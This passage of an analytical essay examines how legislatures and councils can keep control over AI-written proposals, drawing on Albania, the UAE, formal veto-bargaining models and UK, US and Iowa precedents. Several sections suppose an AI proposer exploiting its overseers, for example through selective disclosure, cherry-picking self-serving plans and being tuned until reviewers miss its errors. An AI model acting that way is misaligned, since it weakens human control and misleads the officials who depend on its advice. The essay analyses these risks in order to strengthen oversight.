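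Rama has since described Diella differently to different audiences. At the United Nations on 25 September 2026, he said that his government had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). 24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi* (2026) reported that he said in Paris in November that the government was aiming for procurement done entirely with AI. He had announced this as a decision in 2025 but now described it as a goal. Later that month, Diella's avatar presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* (2026). Diella was acting as a spokesperson in the video, which is not evidence that the system evaluates bids.

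### AI in Albania's parliament

In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament. They would follow the sessions, record what speakers said, brief members who had been absent and suggest whom to answer. He expected them to be ready by the end of 2026. As of early December no public report appears to show any member using one.

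The assistants would work for the people who approve proposals. An AI that reads every document for a busy member could be a good adviser. But the 83 members who would get assistants are a majority of Albania's 140-seat parliament. If AKSHI builds and runs the assistants, as it does Diella, the government will supply the advice its own majority uses to judge its bills. The members would also tend to share the system's errors. Giving the same assistants to the opposition would help somewhat, and letting parliament choose and run its own system would help more.

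Albania's parliament already votes on texts that AI has helped to prepare. The country must align its law with the EU's in order to join, and since 2023 the government has used AI to translate and compare legislation faster. Rama said that year that Albania had adopted only about 500 of 3,484 European measures in a decade, according to Verfassungsblog. His party later said that the country could be ready to join within five years. Adopting the remaining 3,000 or so by then would mean about 600 a year, or more than two every working day. Ministers can adopt some of them without a vote, and their substance comes from the EU rather than from AI. Even so, faster drafting will give members more text to read without giving them more time to read it.

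The Constitutional Court has limited how quickly parliament may act. On 16 September 2025, two days before Diella's video, the majority changed parliament's rules of procedure in a single day and raised the number of standing committees from 8 to 11. Opposition members saw the draft only during the session at which parliament approved it. Fifteen of them spoke, but about procedure rather than the changes themselves. In February 2026 the court unanimously annulled the decision. It held that members must have a reasonable time to study a draft and form an opinion, and that their right to propose alternatives becomes "illusory" if they don't see the draft beforehand.

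That case did not involve AI, but it bears more directly on ratification than the ruling on Diella does. It means that a vote by elected members can be invalid, even with a clear majority, if the minority had no real chance to find out what they were voting on. A government that sent parliament hundreds of machine-drafted bills at short notice could face the same objection. The judgment protects only the opportunity to read, so members who receive a bill in good time and ignore it can still vote for it.

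### An advisory seat in the Emirati cabinet

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven monarchies. Their rulers make up the Federal Supreme Council and choose one of themselves as president, who appoints the prime minister and the other ministers. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026 and would also join the boards of federal bodies and government companies. Its task is to analyse decisions as members discuss them and to give technical advice, but it has no vote.

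Ministers who hear this advice have more freedom than a council under a closed rule. They can accept half of a recommendation, ask for another estimate or drop the subject. The AI's influence is also harder to trace, because it comes before there is a finished proposal. For example, if the system estimates that cutting a fuel subsidy would save 2 billion dirhams, ministers might go on to discuss how to spend the money, relying on an estimate that nobody has approved.

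A further difficulty with putting one system on many boards is that a federal agency might consult it on a plan, and the Cabinet might then consult it on the same plan. The second opinion may only repeat the first and so provide no independent check. A similar problem could affect the AI adviser that the Cabinet approved in September 2026, since it is meant both to make recommendations and to follow up on them. If a policy failed because the adviser's forecast was wrong, ministers would want to learn that from another source.

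### Changing the law with AI

The Emirati government also wants AI to suggest changes to the law. In April 2025 the Cabinet approved a regulatory intelligence office. Its system is supposed to connect federal and local laws with court rulings, administrative procedures and public services, track the effects of laws on people and the economy, and regularly suggest amendments. The government expected it to shorten the legislative process by up to 70 percent.

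A January 2026 white paper develops the idea into a live digital copy of the legal system, which would let officials see how its parts fit together at any moment and test a change before making it. For example, if the law requires a café owner to send the same lease to three agencies, officials could spot the duplication and check which other rules depend on each submission before abolishing two of the three.

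This is a good use of a machine when everyone agrees on what counts as a fault, such as having to send the same lease three times. But a system that looks for laws with bad effects needs a standard for what is bad. For example, a rule on notice periods may make it slower to dismiss workers. The data may include the cost to employers but not the benefit to workers who had time to find another job. An amendment to shorten the notice period would then look like a routine correction.

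Officials and the Cabinet still decide whether to turn a suggested amendment into a bill, and the president and the Supreme Council decide whether the bill becomes law. The office can therefore set part of the agenda but cannot legislate. Its influence will grow with the number of its suggestions, because ministers who receive hundreds of them will have to rely on other people or software to pick out the ones that deserve attention.

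### AI agents in half of government operations

The government went further in 2026 with a plan to run half of its operations with AI agents. An agent might receive an application for a trade licence, check the documents, request a missing one and issue the licence. The agents in effect work under a general mandate, because the Cabinet approves the programme as a whole and no minister sees the individual licence.

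By contrast, the new decree-law requires human review of AI-generated decisions. If an official has to study each licence before it takes effect, the agents will save much less time. If the official looks only at a sample, or at cases the agent marks as doubtful, most applicants will get a decision that no person has considered. Reviewing only some cases may be reasonable for trade licences but a poor arrangement for deportations. So the share of operations that agents run matters less than which operations the government picks and what it accepts as a review.

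### The Federal National Council

The Federal National Council is the closest thing the Emirates has to an elected parliament. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of its 40 members, and citizens whom the rulers have put on voting lists elect the other half.

The council discusses federal bills and may approve, amend or reject them, so on paper it works under an open rule. But under Article 110 of the constitution, if the council amends or rejects a bill against the wishes of the president or the Supreme Council, they can send it back. If the council does not change its position, the president can still enact the bill with the Supreme Council's approval. The council can therefore delay a bill and argue against it, but cannot veto it. The president can also issue decree-laws without a prior vote in the council, and the rule that humans must review AI decisions is itself a decree-law.

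A partly elected council could therefore consider an AI-suggested amendment before it becomes law. If the council approved every such amendment, that would be weak evidence of automation bias, because its members would know that they could not stop the bill by refusing it. Better evidence would be how often they amend AI-suggested bills compared with other bills, and whether the government keeps their changes. This comparison would require the government to label bills that began as AI suggestions.

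The Emirates has probably moved so quickly partly because it has no powerful parliament, so ministers can adopt a new system without persuading an opposition. Its experience may be a good guide to whether AI advice makes an administration faster or its forecasts more accurate. But it may not help predict what elected councillors would do if a rival party found a mistake in the AI's plan the week before an election.

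### How often officials reject the advice

Neither government appears to have published figures on how often people reject or change its AI's recommendations. It isn't clear whether Albania's AI makes recommendations at all.

Procurement would be a good place to start counting experts' corrections, because losing bidders can appeal, and the outcome gives some independent indication of whether a decision was sound. The government could publish the AI's advice at each stage, the expert's decision and the result of any appeal. If experts corrected the advice mostly in cases that would otherwise have gone wrong, their approval would be a real check on the AI. Auditors could also plant a faulty request, such as the one for ambulances that only one dealer can supply, and see whether the expert stops it.

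The Emirati Cabinet is harder to study because it meets in private and ministers can respond to advice during a discussion without clearly accepting or rejecting it. For example, a minister who hears a warning and cuts a programme by a third has neither followed the system nor overruled it. A useful record would have to show what each minister proposed before hearing the advice and what the Cabinet decided afterwards. It would also have to include cases where ministers were right to ignore the system, which only become clear months or years later.

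## Models of a body that can only approve or reject

Even if Albania and the Emirates published how often people rejected an AI's advice, the figures alone would not show how much control those people had. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied this kind of control with simple mathematical models in which one side writes a proposal and the other votes on it. Most of these models were designed for human proposers. They can also describe an AI proposer if its objective replaces the human's preferences, but some of the assumptions then become doubtful.

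### The setter model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) contains the best-known model. In it, an official called the setter, such as a school superintendent, writes a budget that residents must approve in a referendum. The model also applies to a council that votes on a budget proposed by an AI.

Suppose a city can spend anything from 0 to 100 million euros a year on buses. The council's median member would like to spend 50 million, with as many colleagues wanting to spend less as wanting to spend more. The AI's objective gives a lot of weight to passengers and little to taxes, so the plan that scores highest costs 90 million. If the council rejects that plan, spending stays at its current level of 20 million.

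Each councillor judges a plan by its distance from their preferred figure. The median member prefers 50 and the status quo is 20, so that member finds any plan from 20 to 80 at least as good as the status quo. When the median member accepts a plan that raises spending, everyone who prefers a higher figure accepts it too, and together they form a majority. The proposer picks 80, the figure in that range closest to 90. The city then spends 30 more than the median member wants instead of 30 less, which leaves that member no better off.

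*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) gives the general rule for which proposals a voter will accept. If the status quo q is below the voter's preferred figure p, the voter accepts anything from q to 2p − q. Suppose the voter prefers 50 and the proposer wants 90. If the status quo is 45, the voter accepts anything from 45 to 55, so the proposer gets 55. If the status quo is 0, the voter accepts anything from 0 to 100, so the proposer gets 90.

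| Status quo | Plans the council accepts | Result under a closed rule | Result under an open rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 | 50 |

Under an open rule, a councillor can move to change 80 to 50. The median member and everyone who wants to spend less will vote for the change. The same majority would reject any later amendment to a higher figure, and the median member and everyone who wants to spend more would reject a lower one, so the result is 50 whatever the status quo.

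Without a veto, the proposer would set spending at 90. The veto therefore lowers spending by 35 when the status quo is 45, by 10 when it is 20, and not at all when it is 0. A veto protects a council least when the status quo is worst, because rejecting the plan would then mainly harm the council itself.

Councillors can even approve a plan that all of them think is too expensive. Suppose five councillors want to spend 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. If the status quo is 0, a plan to spend 90 passes by three votes to two, although all five would rather spend 70. Romer and Rosenthal give a similar example about replacing a bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve an expensive new one even though they would all prefer a cheaper one.

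In the model, a council can also gain by giving up some control. If it lets the transport office spend 45 without a vote, the status quo rises from 20 to 45 and the final budget falls from 80 to 55. For this reason Romer and Rosenthal doubted a plan, then before the US Congress, to make federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. Most members would accept a larger budget rather than lose a programme they wanted to keep, so the agency that runs it could ask for more.

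Their setter has no control over the status quo, which the law usually fixes. In Oregon, for example, the amount that a school district could raise without a vote depended on its finances in 1916. An AI that also runs the buses can change the status quo, and so can the passage of time. If a city has laid off its planners, rejecting the AI's plan leaves it with an old timetable that nobody can revise. As that timetable gets worse each year, the veto gets weaker without anyone having voted for the change. A city could slow this by keeping enough staff to run and update last year's plan.

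The model also assumes that everyone knows what the others want and what the plan would do, that there is only one vote, and that an indifferent councillor votes yes. The last assumption hardly matters, since the proposer could win over indifferent councillors by asking for 79.9 instead of 80, but the others matter a good deal.

### Why approval rates mislead

In all these cases the council approves the proposal, which is 55, 80 or 90 depending on the status quo, so its approval rate is 100 percent. The rate would be the same if the proposer's objective were 50, like the council's, because it would propose 50 and the council would approve. It would also be the same if the councillors signed everything without reading it, in which case the proposer would ask for 90 and get it.

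So a careful council with a status quo of 45 has the same voting record as one that approves proposals without reading them, even though the careful council has brought the budget down from 90 to 55. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the power of a veto can't be inferred from how often it is used. Likewise, a high approval rate alone doesn't show that a real legislature is a rubber stamp.

Better evidence would come from comparing the plan the council received with the plan it would have received if there had been no vote. This is mostly guesswork when a human minister drafts the plan, but auditors could run an AI system twice, with and without information about what councillors will accept, and see how the plans differ.

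The argument depends on a proposer that anticipates the vote. A system that knows nothing about the councillors would propose 90 every time. With a status quo of 20, they would reject it, because 90 is 40 away from the median member's ideal and 20 is only 30 away. The city would be stuck at 20 even though both sides prefer 60 to 20. Vetoes would be common, and a council that approved everything would deserve suspicion. This probably wouldn't last, because operators who saw plans keep failing would add the council's limits to the objective or train the system on which plans had passed. A system rewarded for approvals could arrive at 80 without anyone intending to exploit the council.

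### Uncertainty and repeated votes

Vetoes also happen when a proposer misjudges the council. Suppose the status quo is 20, the proposer wants 90, and it isn't sure whether the median member wants 50 or 40. A member who wants 50 accepts up to 80, but one who wants 40 accepts only up to 60. Proposing 60 passes either way but leaves the proposer 30 short of its goal. Proposing 80 leaves it 10 short if the plan passes and 70 short if it fails. By Cameron and McCarty's formula, proposing 80 is worthwhile if the chance that the member wants 40 is below one third.

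The resulting vetoes reflect the proposer's bad luck more than the council's diligence. They should become rarer as proposers get better at predicting votes, and an AI that has read all the councillors' speeches and voting records may predict very well. This would be bad for a council whose median member wants 50, because an unsure proposer might ask for only 60 to reduce the risk of a veto, while a well-informed one would ask for 80.

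If there is more than one round, councillors can use rejections to bargain. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) studies a veto player who rejects proposals that are better than the status quo in order to get even better ones. A median member who wants 50 might reject 70, hoping that the proposer will conclude that the council wants 40 and come back with 60. This is risky near a deadline, since there may be no second proposal.

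More rounds can also help the proposer, particularly when plans differ in several ways, not just cost. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) analyses a proposer who can respond to each vote with a new proposal. Its example has four policies, which could be bus plans A, B, C and D. The proposer ranks them in that order, and D is the status quo. The three voters rank them D-A-B-C, B-C-D-A and C-D-A-B, so all three prefer the status quo, D, to the proposer's favourite, A.

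With three votes before the deadline, the proposer still gets A. It first proposes C against D. The voters can work out that if C passes, the proposer will follow it with B and then A, each of which beats the plan before it by two votes to one. If they reject C, the proposer has time only to propose C again and then B, so the city ends up with B. Two of the three prefer A to B, so they vote for C, and the city ends up with A, which all three like less than D. They would all be better off if they agreed to reject every proposal, but two of them prefer C to D and would break the agreement at the last vote.

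With a single vote, the proposer could have got only C. The result requires a deadline and a single proposer, and it applies to almost any problem in which policies differ in three or more respects, as most city budgets do. A human committee chair needs time to draft a new bill after every vote, while an AI could have one ready in minutes, so the model may fit an AI proposer better than the human ones it was written about. A council could protect itself by limiting how many plans it considers on the same subject each year, or by letting its own members make proposals.

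### Information under open and closed rules

So far the open rule looks better for the council, since it gives the median member exactly what he or she wants. But amending a plan well takes knowledge, and an expert may share less of it when the council can change the plan. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, used this loss of information to explain why the US House of Representatives so often gave up its right to amend its committees' bills.

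Suppose the council wants total spending on buses to be 100. A national grant will cover some of it, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely, and the city pays the rest. An expert knows the size of the grant but would like total spending to be 110. If the council believed whatever figure the expert gave, the expert would understate the grant by 10. Councillors know this, so they don't believe an exact figure.

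Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas imply that under an open rule the expert can credibly tell the council only whether the grant is above or below 70. If it is below, the council assumes an average of 35 and pays 65. If it is above, the council pays 15. The buses therefore get 70 when the grant turns out to be 5, and 134 when it is 69. The two sides disagree by only 10, but this prevents the expert from credibly giving a more precise figure, which leads to much bigger errors.

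Under a closed rule, the council can only accept the expert's figure or pay a default sum, say 50. For grants below 20 or above 60, the expert proposes a payment that brings the total to 110, and the council accepts because the default would be worse. The council then overspends by 10 but avoids the large errors. Its typical error (the root mean square) is about 12, compared with about 18 under the open rule. But if the expert wanted to overspend by more than about 16, the open rule would be better for the council, provided the expert did the research under both rules.

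Gilligan and Krehbiel also argue that experts have less reason to do research if the council will use it to get its own way. This is a weak argument for a closed rule when the expert is an AI, because the city can order the analysis and pay for it. The worry about vague or slanted information still applies, but only if the system's estimates serve the same objective as its plans. The city could avoid this by having one system, judged only on accuracy, estimate the grant and another write the plan.

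A proposer who also decides what gets tested has more power. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, found that a proposer who expects enough disagreement does best by revealing only part of the truth, and that a test with two possible results is sufficient. An AI might run a simulation and truthfully report only whether a bus plan "meets demand", with the threshold set just high enough for a pass to persuade the council. Councillors would be in a stronger position if they asked for the full forecast.

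A council needs to know how far the proposer's aims are from its own to choose the right rule, but it may not know this when the proposer is an AI. The supplier may have kept the objective secret, or training may have produced a system whose aims differ slightly from what its makers intended. *Legislative committees as information intermediaries* finds that when a lobbyist's bias is large, a legislature does best with an open rule and a committee that is biased against the lobbyist. For a council, the equivalent would be a review committee led by councillors who distrust the AI.

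### Several proposals and rival proposers

In the setter model, the council doesn't need to know what the proposer wants, since it can see that the plan costs 80 and compare that with 20. The proposer's aims matter when councillors can't judge the plan, because they then have to ask why they received this one out of all the possible plans.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows how this question can ruin a relationship in which both sides have plenty to gain. In its model, a proposer privately sees a set of workable policies and picks one, and a responder can evaluate the choice only some of the time. The main example has eight policies, and the responder has a one in four chance of being able to evaluate the one chosen. A policy chosen at random would benefit both sides about 86 percent of the time.

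If responders who couldn't judge the proposal always said yes, the proposer would often pick something that benefited only itself. If they always said no, the proposer would have no reason to pick such a policy, so saying yes would be safe. In the model, both sides therefore vary their choices. The proposer makes a mutually beneficial proposal about 84 percent of the time, but responders who can't evaluate it accept only 17 percent of the time. Overall, about two thirds of proposals fail. Both sides would do better if someone drew a policy at random from the eight.

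Requiring the proposer to offer several options can make things worse. When the proposer must offer two of the eight policies, a responder who can't evaluate them rejects both, because the proposer can include one good option for a responder who knows the difference and one selfish option for a responder who doesn't. A long enough menu restores trust, but in this example it must contain at least 37 percent of the workable policies when there are many of them. An AI that has found 100,000 workable timetables would have to show the council 37,000.

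Random selection is more practical. The council's staff could randomly draw a few timetables from all those that meet the council's limits, which would at least let councillors compare the AI's proposal with an ordinary alternative. Random selection does well in the model only because the model assumes that policies are good for the responder on average, so the limits would have to be strict enough to make that true of the timetables.

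The model also suggests that an AI's speed could make a council trust it less. A proposer that finds policies faster can wait for one that suits it especially well, so the responder has more reason to be wary. In one version of the example, doubling the proposer's speed cuts its own payoff by 44 percent and the responder's by 35 percent. Ali, Mihm and Siga find that both sides can gain when the responder is more likely to understand the proposal, which is a good argument for giving a council its own analysts. The proposer would also gain if it could commit to proposing only policies that benefit both sides. A city could publish the AI's objective and let outsiders repeat the search, a check that no minister can offer. But this would prove little if the system's behaviour didn't match its published objective.

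All this assumes that councillors are suspicious enough. A council with automation bias would instead accept self-serving proposals along with the good ones.

Rival proposers can help more than a menu from one proposer. In the bus budget example, where the status quo is 20, a second system might want to spend only 10. If the first system offers 80, the second can offer 21, which is closer to the 50 that the median member wants. The first can then offer 78, the second 23, and so on until they meet at 50. But if the second system also wants 90, it has no reason to undercut an offer of 80. Buying a second AI from another supplier and giving it the same objective would therefore not change the result, unless the suppliers earned money only when the council chose their plan. Romer and Rosenthal ended their paper by asking whether competition to be the setter would bring the result all the way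 to the median, and the answer seems to depend on what the competitors want.

*Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Krishna, 2001) found that when advisers have differing interests, the legislature can get all their information under an open rule but never under a closed one. When the advisers are like-minded, some information is lost under every rule, but less is lost under the closed rule. In the grant example, a council that has heard from an expert who wants to overspend should look for one who wants to underspend.

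### A thousand proposals a year

The models above deal with one decision at a time, but an AI could send a council far more proposals than the council can study. Suppose it sends 1,000 a year, of which 20 are harmful, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly reject 5 percent of the sound ones. These rates are invented, though experiments have measured how well people catch a machine's mistakes.

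The reviewers stop 12 harmful proposals and let 8 through. They also reject 49 of the 980 sound ones, so about 80 percent of their 61 vetoes are mistakes. The council still does much better than chance, since 61 random vetoes would have stopped only one or two harmful proposals. Its vetoes are worthwhile if stopping a harmful proposal is worth more than about four times what the city loses by rejecting a sound one. That is easily true of a bridge that might collapse, but perhaps not of a parking rule.

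Councillors may not see it that way, because they will hear from the people whose good projects they blocked but won't see the harm they prevented. After a year in which four out of five vetoes were wrong, they could reasonably decide to trust the system more, and they would then catch fewer than 12 bad proposals.

They also have only 12 minutes for each proposal, including debate and voting, if the council sits for 200 hours a year. The council could instead spend one minute on each of 900 routine proposals and nearly two hours on each of the other 100. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly suggests using an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity to determine when humans decide, because AI agents take too many actions for people to approve one by one.

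Someone then has to choose the 100. If the AI that wrote the proposals also sorts them, a proposal with a harm it failed to foresee will probably end up in the routine pile. Permanent rules would be safer, such as a full review for anything that costs more than a million euros or that the city can't undo within a year.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers' 60 percent catch rate is fixed, but it may depend on how operators adjust the system. If they keep adjusting it until more of its proposals pass, they remove the mistakes that councillors notice and leave the ones they don't. The catch rate would then fall while the approval rate rose, and to outsiders the system would appear to be improving.

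### A council that reads the same summary

A council's size could make up for the weaknesses of its individual members. This is the idea behind the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If 101 councillors judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right about whether a plan is harmful, a majority of them will be right about 98 percent of the time. Adding more such members brings that figure closer to 100 percent.

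If all 101 members vote as the same summary suggests, they are all right or all wrong, and the majority is right only 60 percent of the time, no more often than a single member would be. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the classical theorem is unrealistic for courtrooms and many expert panels because the members' votes depend on the truth only through the evidence they share. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors doesn't help.

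Most councils would fall somewhere between these extremes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth when its members' errors are correlated. With a correlation of only 0.1, a council of 101 is worth about nine independent voters, and a council of 1,000 is worth only about ten. If nine independent voters are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 73 percent of the time.

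Many councillors already voted with their party before AI, so their judgments were not independent then either. But parties usually disagree with one another, and an opposition has a motive to look for its own evidence. If government and opposition relied on the same AI summary, both could miss the same problems, which would weaken this protection. Albania plans AI assistants for 83 members of parliament, all on the government's side, so the risk of shared oversights there is limited to that side.

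Using several AI advisers helps only if they make different mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers that are each right 70 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.5, they are all wrong on about 15 questions in 1,000. Correlated advisers also disagree less often, so councillors get fewer warnings that a question is difficult. Unanimous advice from 14 correlated systems can look like overwhelming evidence when it is little better than advice from a few.

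It is hard to know how correlated real systems are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which matters more to a council than how often they agree overall. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Agreement of this kind is still a problem for a council, because if every adviser fails on the hard questions, a second opinion is least useful when councillors most want one.

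A council could preserve some independence by having a few members study the raw data and write down their views before anyone reads the AI's summary. It could also give different groups of members different advisers. Either would take time that a council with 12 minutes per proposal doesn't have, so it would have to save them for the biggest decisions.

The jury theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether a plan will exceed its budget. The choice between running buses on busy roads and running them to distant suburbs has no right answer for independent councillors to converge on, however many there are. A shared summary can still distort that decision if it reports passengers per euro and leaves out who would lose their only bus.

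## How often legislatures reject proposals they did not write

For decades, legislatures have voted on proposals they did not write and could not change. In three long-running cases, rejection rates range from almost zero to nearly half.

| | UK statutory instruments | US base closures | Iowa electoral maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Ministers | An independent commission | Nonpartisan staff |
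| Can legislators amend? | Almost never | No | Only the third plan |
| Result if nobody votes | Usually stays law | Closures go ahead | No new map |
| Rejected | 16 of about 169,000 | None of 5 lists | 4 of 9 plans |

### Statutory instruments in the United Kingdom

An Act of the British Parliament often settles a policy in outline and leaves the details to ministers, who write them in statutory instruments. These have the force of law, and Parliament can usually only accept or reject them as they stand. Ministers made between 3,000 and 3,500 a year from the early 1990s to 2015, and around 1,200 of them came before Parliament for scrutiny each year, according to *The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee. Members of Parliament still have more than 1,000 a year to review, according to *Evidence to the House of Commons Modernisation Committee* (2025)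 by the Hansard Society, a charity that researches Parliament.

A 2014 count found that the UK Parliament had rejected 16 of more than 169,000 statutory instruments since 1950, or 0.01 percent. The elected House of Commons rejected 11 and the unelected House of Lords 5. The percentage understates how often Parliament rejected the instruments it scrutinised, because most never came up for scrutiny. If about a third did throughout the period, Parliament rejected roughly one in 3,500 of those.

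About a quarter of instruments need express approval from both Houses, which Parliament calls the affirmative procedure. About three quarters go through the negative procedure, in which the minister usually signs the instrument into law first, and it stays in force unless either House votes to annul it within a set period, normally 40 days. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* records that the Commons last refused an affirmative instrument in 1978 and last annulled a negative one in 1979.

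Requiring a vote seems to make rejection only slightly more likely. Six of the Commons' 11 rejections were annulments under the negative procedure, so the other five were presumably refusals of affirmative instruments. If affirmative instruments have always made up a quarter of the total, MPs have rejected them at about two and a half times the rate of negative ones, but both rates are close to zero.

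The choice of procedure has more effect on whether MPs get to discuss an instrument. Ministers laid over 800 negative instruments before Parliament in the 2019–21 session, and MPs tabled motions against 13 of them. The government, which controls most of the Commons' timetable, found time to debate eight of the 13, but five of those debates took place after the 40-day deadline (Fox and Fowler, 2021, *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*). In 2023 the deadline passed on two contentious instruments before MPs had debated either, according to the Hansard Society's *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system*. One controlled trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, and the other blocked a Scottish law on gender recognition. MPs had a legal right to annul both, but the ministers who had written them could decide whether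 MPs got to vote on doing so.

MPs do debate affirmative instruments, usually in a committee of 16 to 18 members. *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* (England, 2024) explains that party managers in effect choose the members. The committee may debate for up to 90 minutes but takes 30 on average, and in early 2024 eight committees finished in under 10. Members agree only that they have "considered" the instrument. The full House then votes on another day without debate.

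The Constitution Committee concluded that without a real risk of defeat or any chance to amend, Parliament was "doing little more than rubber-stamping" ministers' instruments. It called this constitutionally unacceptable.

Party loyalty explains much of the Commons' record. The governing party usually has a majority there, so its MPs would have to defeat their own minister to reject a proposal. No party has a majority in the Lords, but its members are unelected and reluctant to overrule elected politicians. Strathclyde (2015), in a review for the government, described a convention since 1968 that the Lords should not reject statutory instruments. While the review was still under way, Blackwell wrote in *Delegated Legislation* that the convention had broken down in 1999 and that Lord Strathclyde himself had declared it dead.

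The government commissioned that review after the Lords voted in October 2015 to delay cuts to tax credits, a benefit for people on low incomes. The delay was to last until ministers produced an independent analysis and a plan to protect those affected. The government postponed the cuts and then abandoned them. Such votes remain rare. In February 2026, for example, the Lords defeated a motion to reject new public order rules by 295 votes to 62, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026).

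### Proposals to give Parliament more say

The Hansard Society wants Parliament to spend its time on the instruments that deserve it. Its *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023) suggested that a committee of both Houses, helped by a new office of specialist staff, should sort all instruments by importance. Ministers could sign most of them straight away. Permanent committees of MPs would examine the rest and could question ministers and officials. If a minister failed to supply the necessary information, approval would take longer.

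MPs still couldn't rewrite an instrument, but they could approve it on condition that the minister made certain changes. This falls between an open and a closed rule. It would suit an optimised AI plan fairly well, since councillors could name the change they wanted and have the system rework the rest. They would then have to check what else had changed.

Some parliamentarians oppose any general power to amend statutory instruments. Baroness Smith of Basildon, who led the opposition in the Lords, told the Constitution Committee that such a power would make it very easy to rerun the arguments about the original Act. The Lords committee that reviews the policy in these instruments objected that their whole point is to leave Parliament more time for major matters. Sorting would meet much of that objection, since only a minority of instruments would get a full debate.

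Reform has moved slowly. The Commons Procedure Committee has also proposed sorting instruments, but the Hansard Society says the committee lacked the political capital to engage the leaders of either main party. An opposition that expects to govern soon also has a reason to leave ministers' powers alone. The Lords may get more time for this kind of legislation. In April 2026, a Lords committee recommended an extra weekly sitting of up to three hours for it, according to Westminster Brief's *Procedure and Privileges Committee* (2026).

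### Military base closures in the United States

The US Congress deliberately made rejection difficult, unlike British MPs, who never chose to reject so little. In 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, it let an independent commission recommend which military bases to close. Once the president had approved the commission's list and sent it to Congress, the list took effect automatically unless Congress enacted a joint resolution rejecting all of it within 45 days, not counting longer recesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Consideration of a BRAC Commission Report* (2015).

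Congress limited its own power over base closures because closing a base saves money for the whole country but eliminates jobs in one place. The Defense Department had closed hardly any major bases in the decade before 1988, and the usual explanation is that members of Congress protected the bases in their own districts.

Suppose a list proposes closing military bases in 30 of the 435 House districts. If members could amend the list, each of the 30 would move to remove the base in their own district, and they would support one another's motions. Members who feared for their own bases in a later round might help them, and little of the list would survive. If the House must accept or reject the whole list, those 30 can vote against it and tell their voters that they fought it, while the other 405 can vote for the savings without having chosen which bases to close.

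All five lists of closures took effect. In 2005 Ray LaHood, a Republican from Illinois, sponsored a resolution to block the last of them. The House Armed Services Committee advised against it by 43 votes to 14, according to the record of the debate on GovInfo. In that debate, a member cited the commission's estimate that the closures would save more than $15 billion over two decades. The House defeated the resolution by 324 votes to 85, according to Voteview's *109th Congress > House > Vote 547*.

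LaHood's joint resolution received about a fifth of the votes cast, and even a narrow majority would probably have changed nothing. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and the president had already approved the list.

Members of Congress did get their vote, though, which British MPs often don't. Both countries treated silence as approval, but the US law set deadlines for the armed services committees and allowed members to take a resolution away from a committee that failed to act on it. The Congressional Research Service explained in 2005 that these rules were meant to prevent anyone from delaying a resolution for long or killing it outright.

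Congress also controlled whether there would be a list at all. The commission's authority expired, and when the Defense Department asked for another round in 2015, Congress didn't authorise one. The count of zero rejections doesn't include this power to refuse to start the procedure.

A city council that has to close 12 bus routes faces much the same problem, since every councillor has a route to defend. An all-or-nothing vote on an AI's list is easier to justify if the council has first decided that 12 routes must close and on what grounds, and much harder if the AI or its operators also made the decision to close routes.

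### Electoral maps in Iowa

In Iowa, the nonpartisan Legislative Services Agency draws the districts for both chambers of the state legislature and for the US House. Its staff may not use election results, party registration or the addresses of sitting members. After public hearings, legislators must accept or reject the plan without amending it, and they can't block it in committee. If they reject it, the agency has 35 days to send another, according to Ballotpedia's *Redistricting in Iowa after the 2010 census*. Legislators can't amend the second plan either, but if they reject it, they can amend a third like any other bill, according to Iowa Public Radio (2021).

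Iowa legislators accepted the third redistricting plan in 1981, the first in 1991, the second in 2001 and the first in 2011, according to the Greater Des Moines Partnership's *Iowa Redistricting in 2021*. In 2021 they accepted the second. Across those five rounds they voted on nine plans, rejected four and amended none, although they could have made amendments in 1981.

Iowa has quickly produced new redistricting plans after rejections. In 2001 the state Senate defeated the first plan on 2 May and the next day adopted a resolution giving its reasons. According to the Iowa Legislature's *Second Redistricting Plan*, the staff then considered only congressional maps whose district populations were at least as equal as those in the first plan. The senators could therefore ask for a different map without getting one that did worse on population equality, the main numerical standard.

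On 5 October 2021, the Senate rejected the first redistricting plan. The staff delivered another on 21 October (McDermott and Cook, *Second Redistricting Plan*, 2021). The legislature approved it a week later, and the governor signed it on 4 November, according to Loyola Law School. Critics had called the first plan a "radical realignment of the state's political dynamics", and the second was closer to the existing congressional map, according to Common Cause's review of the process.

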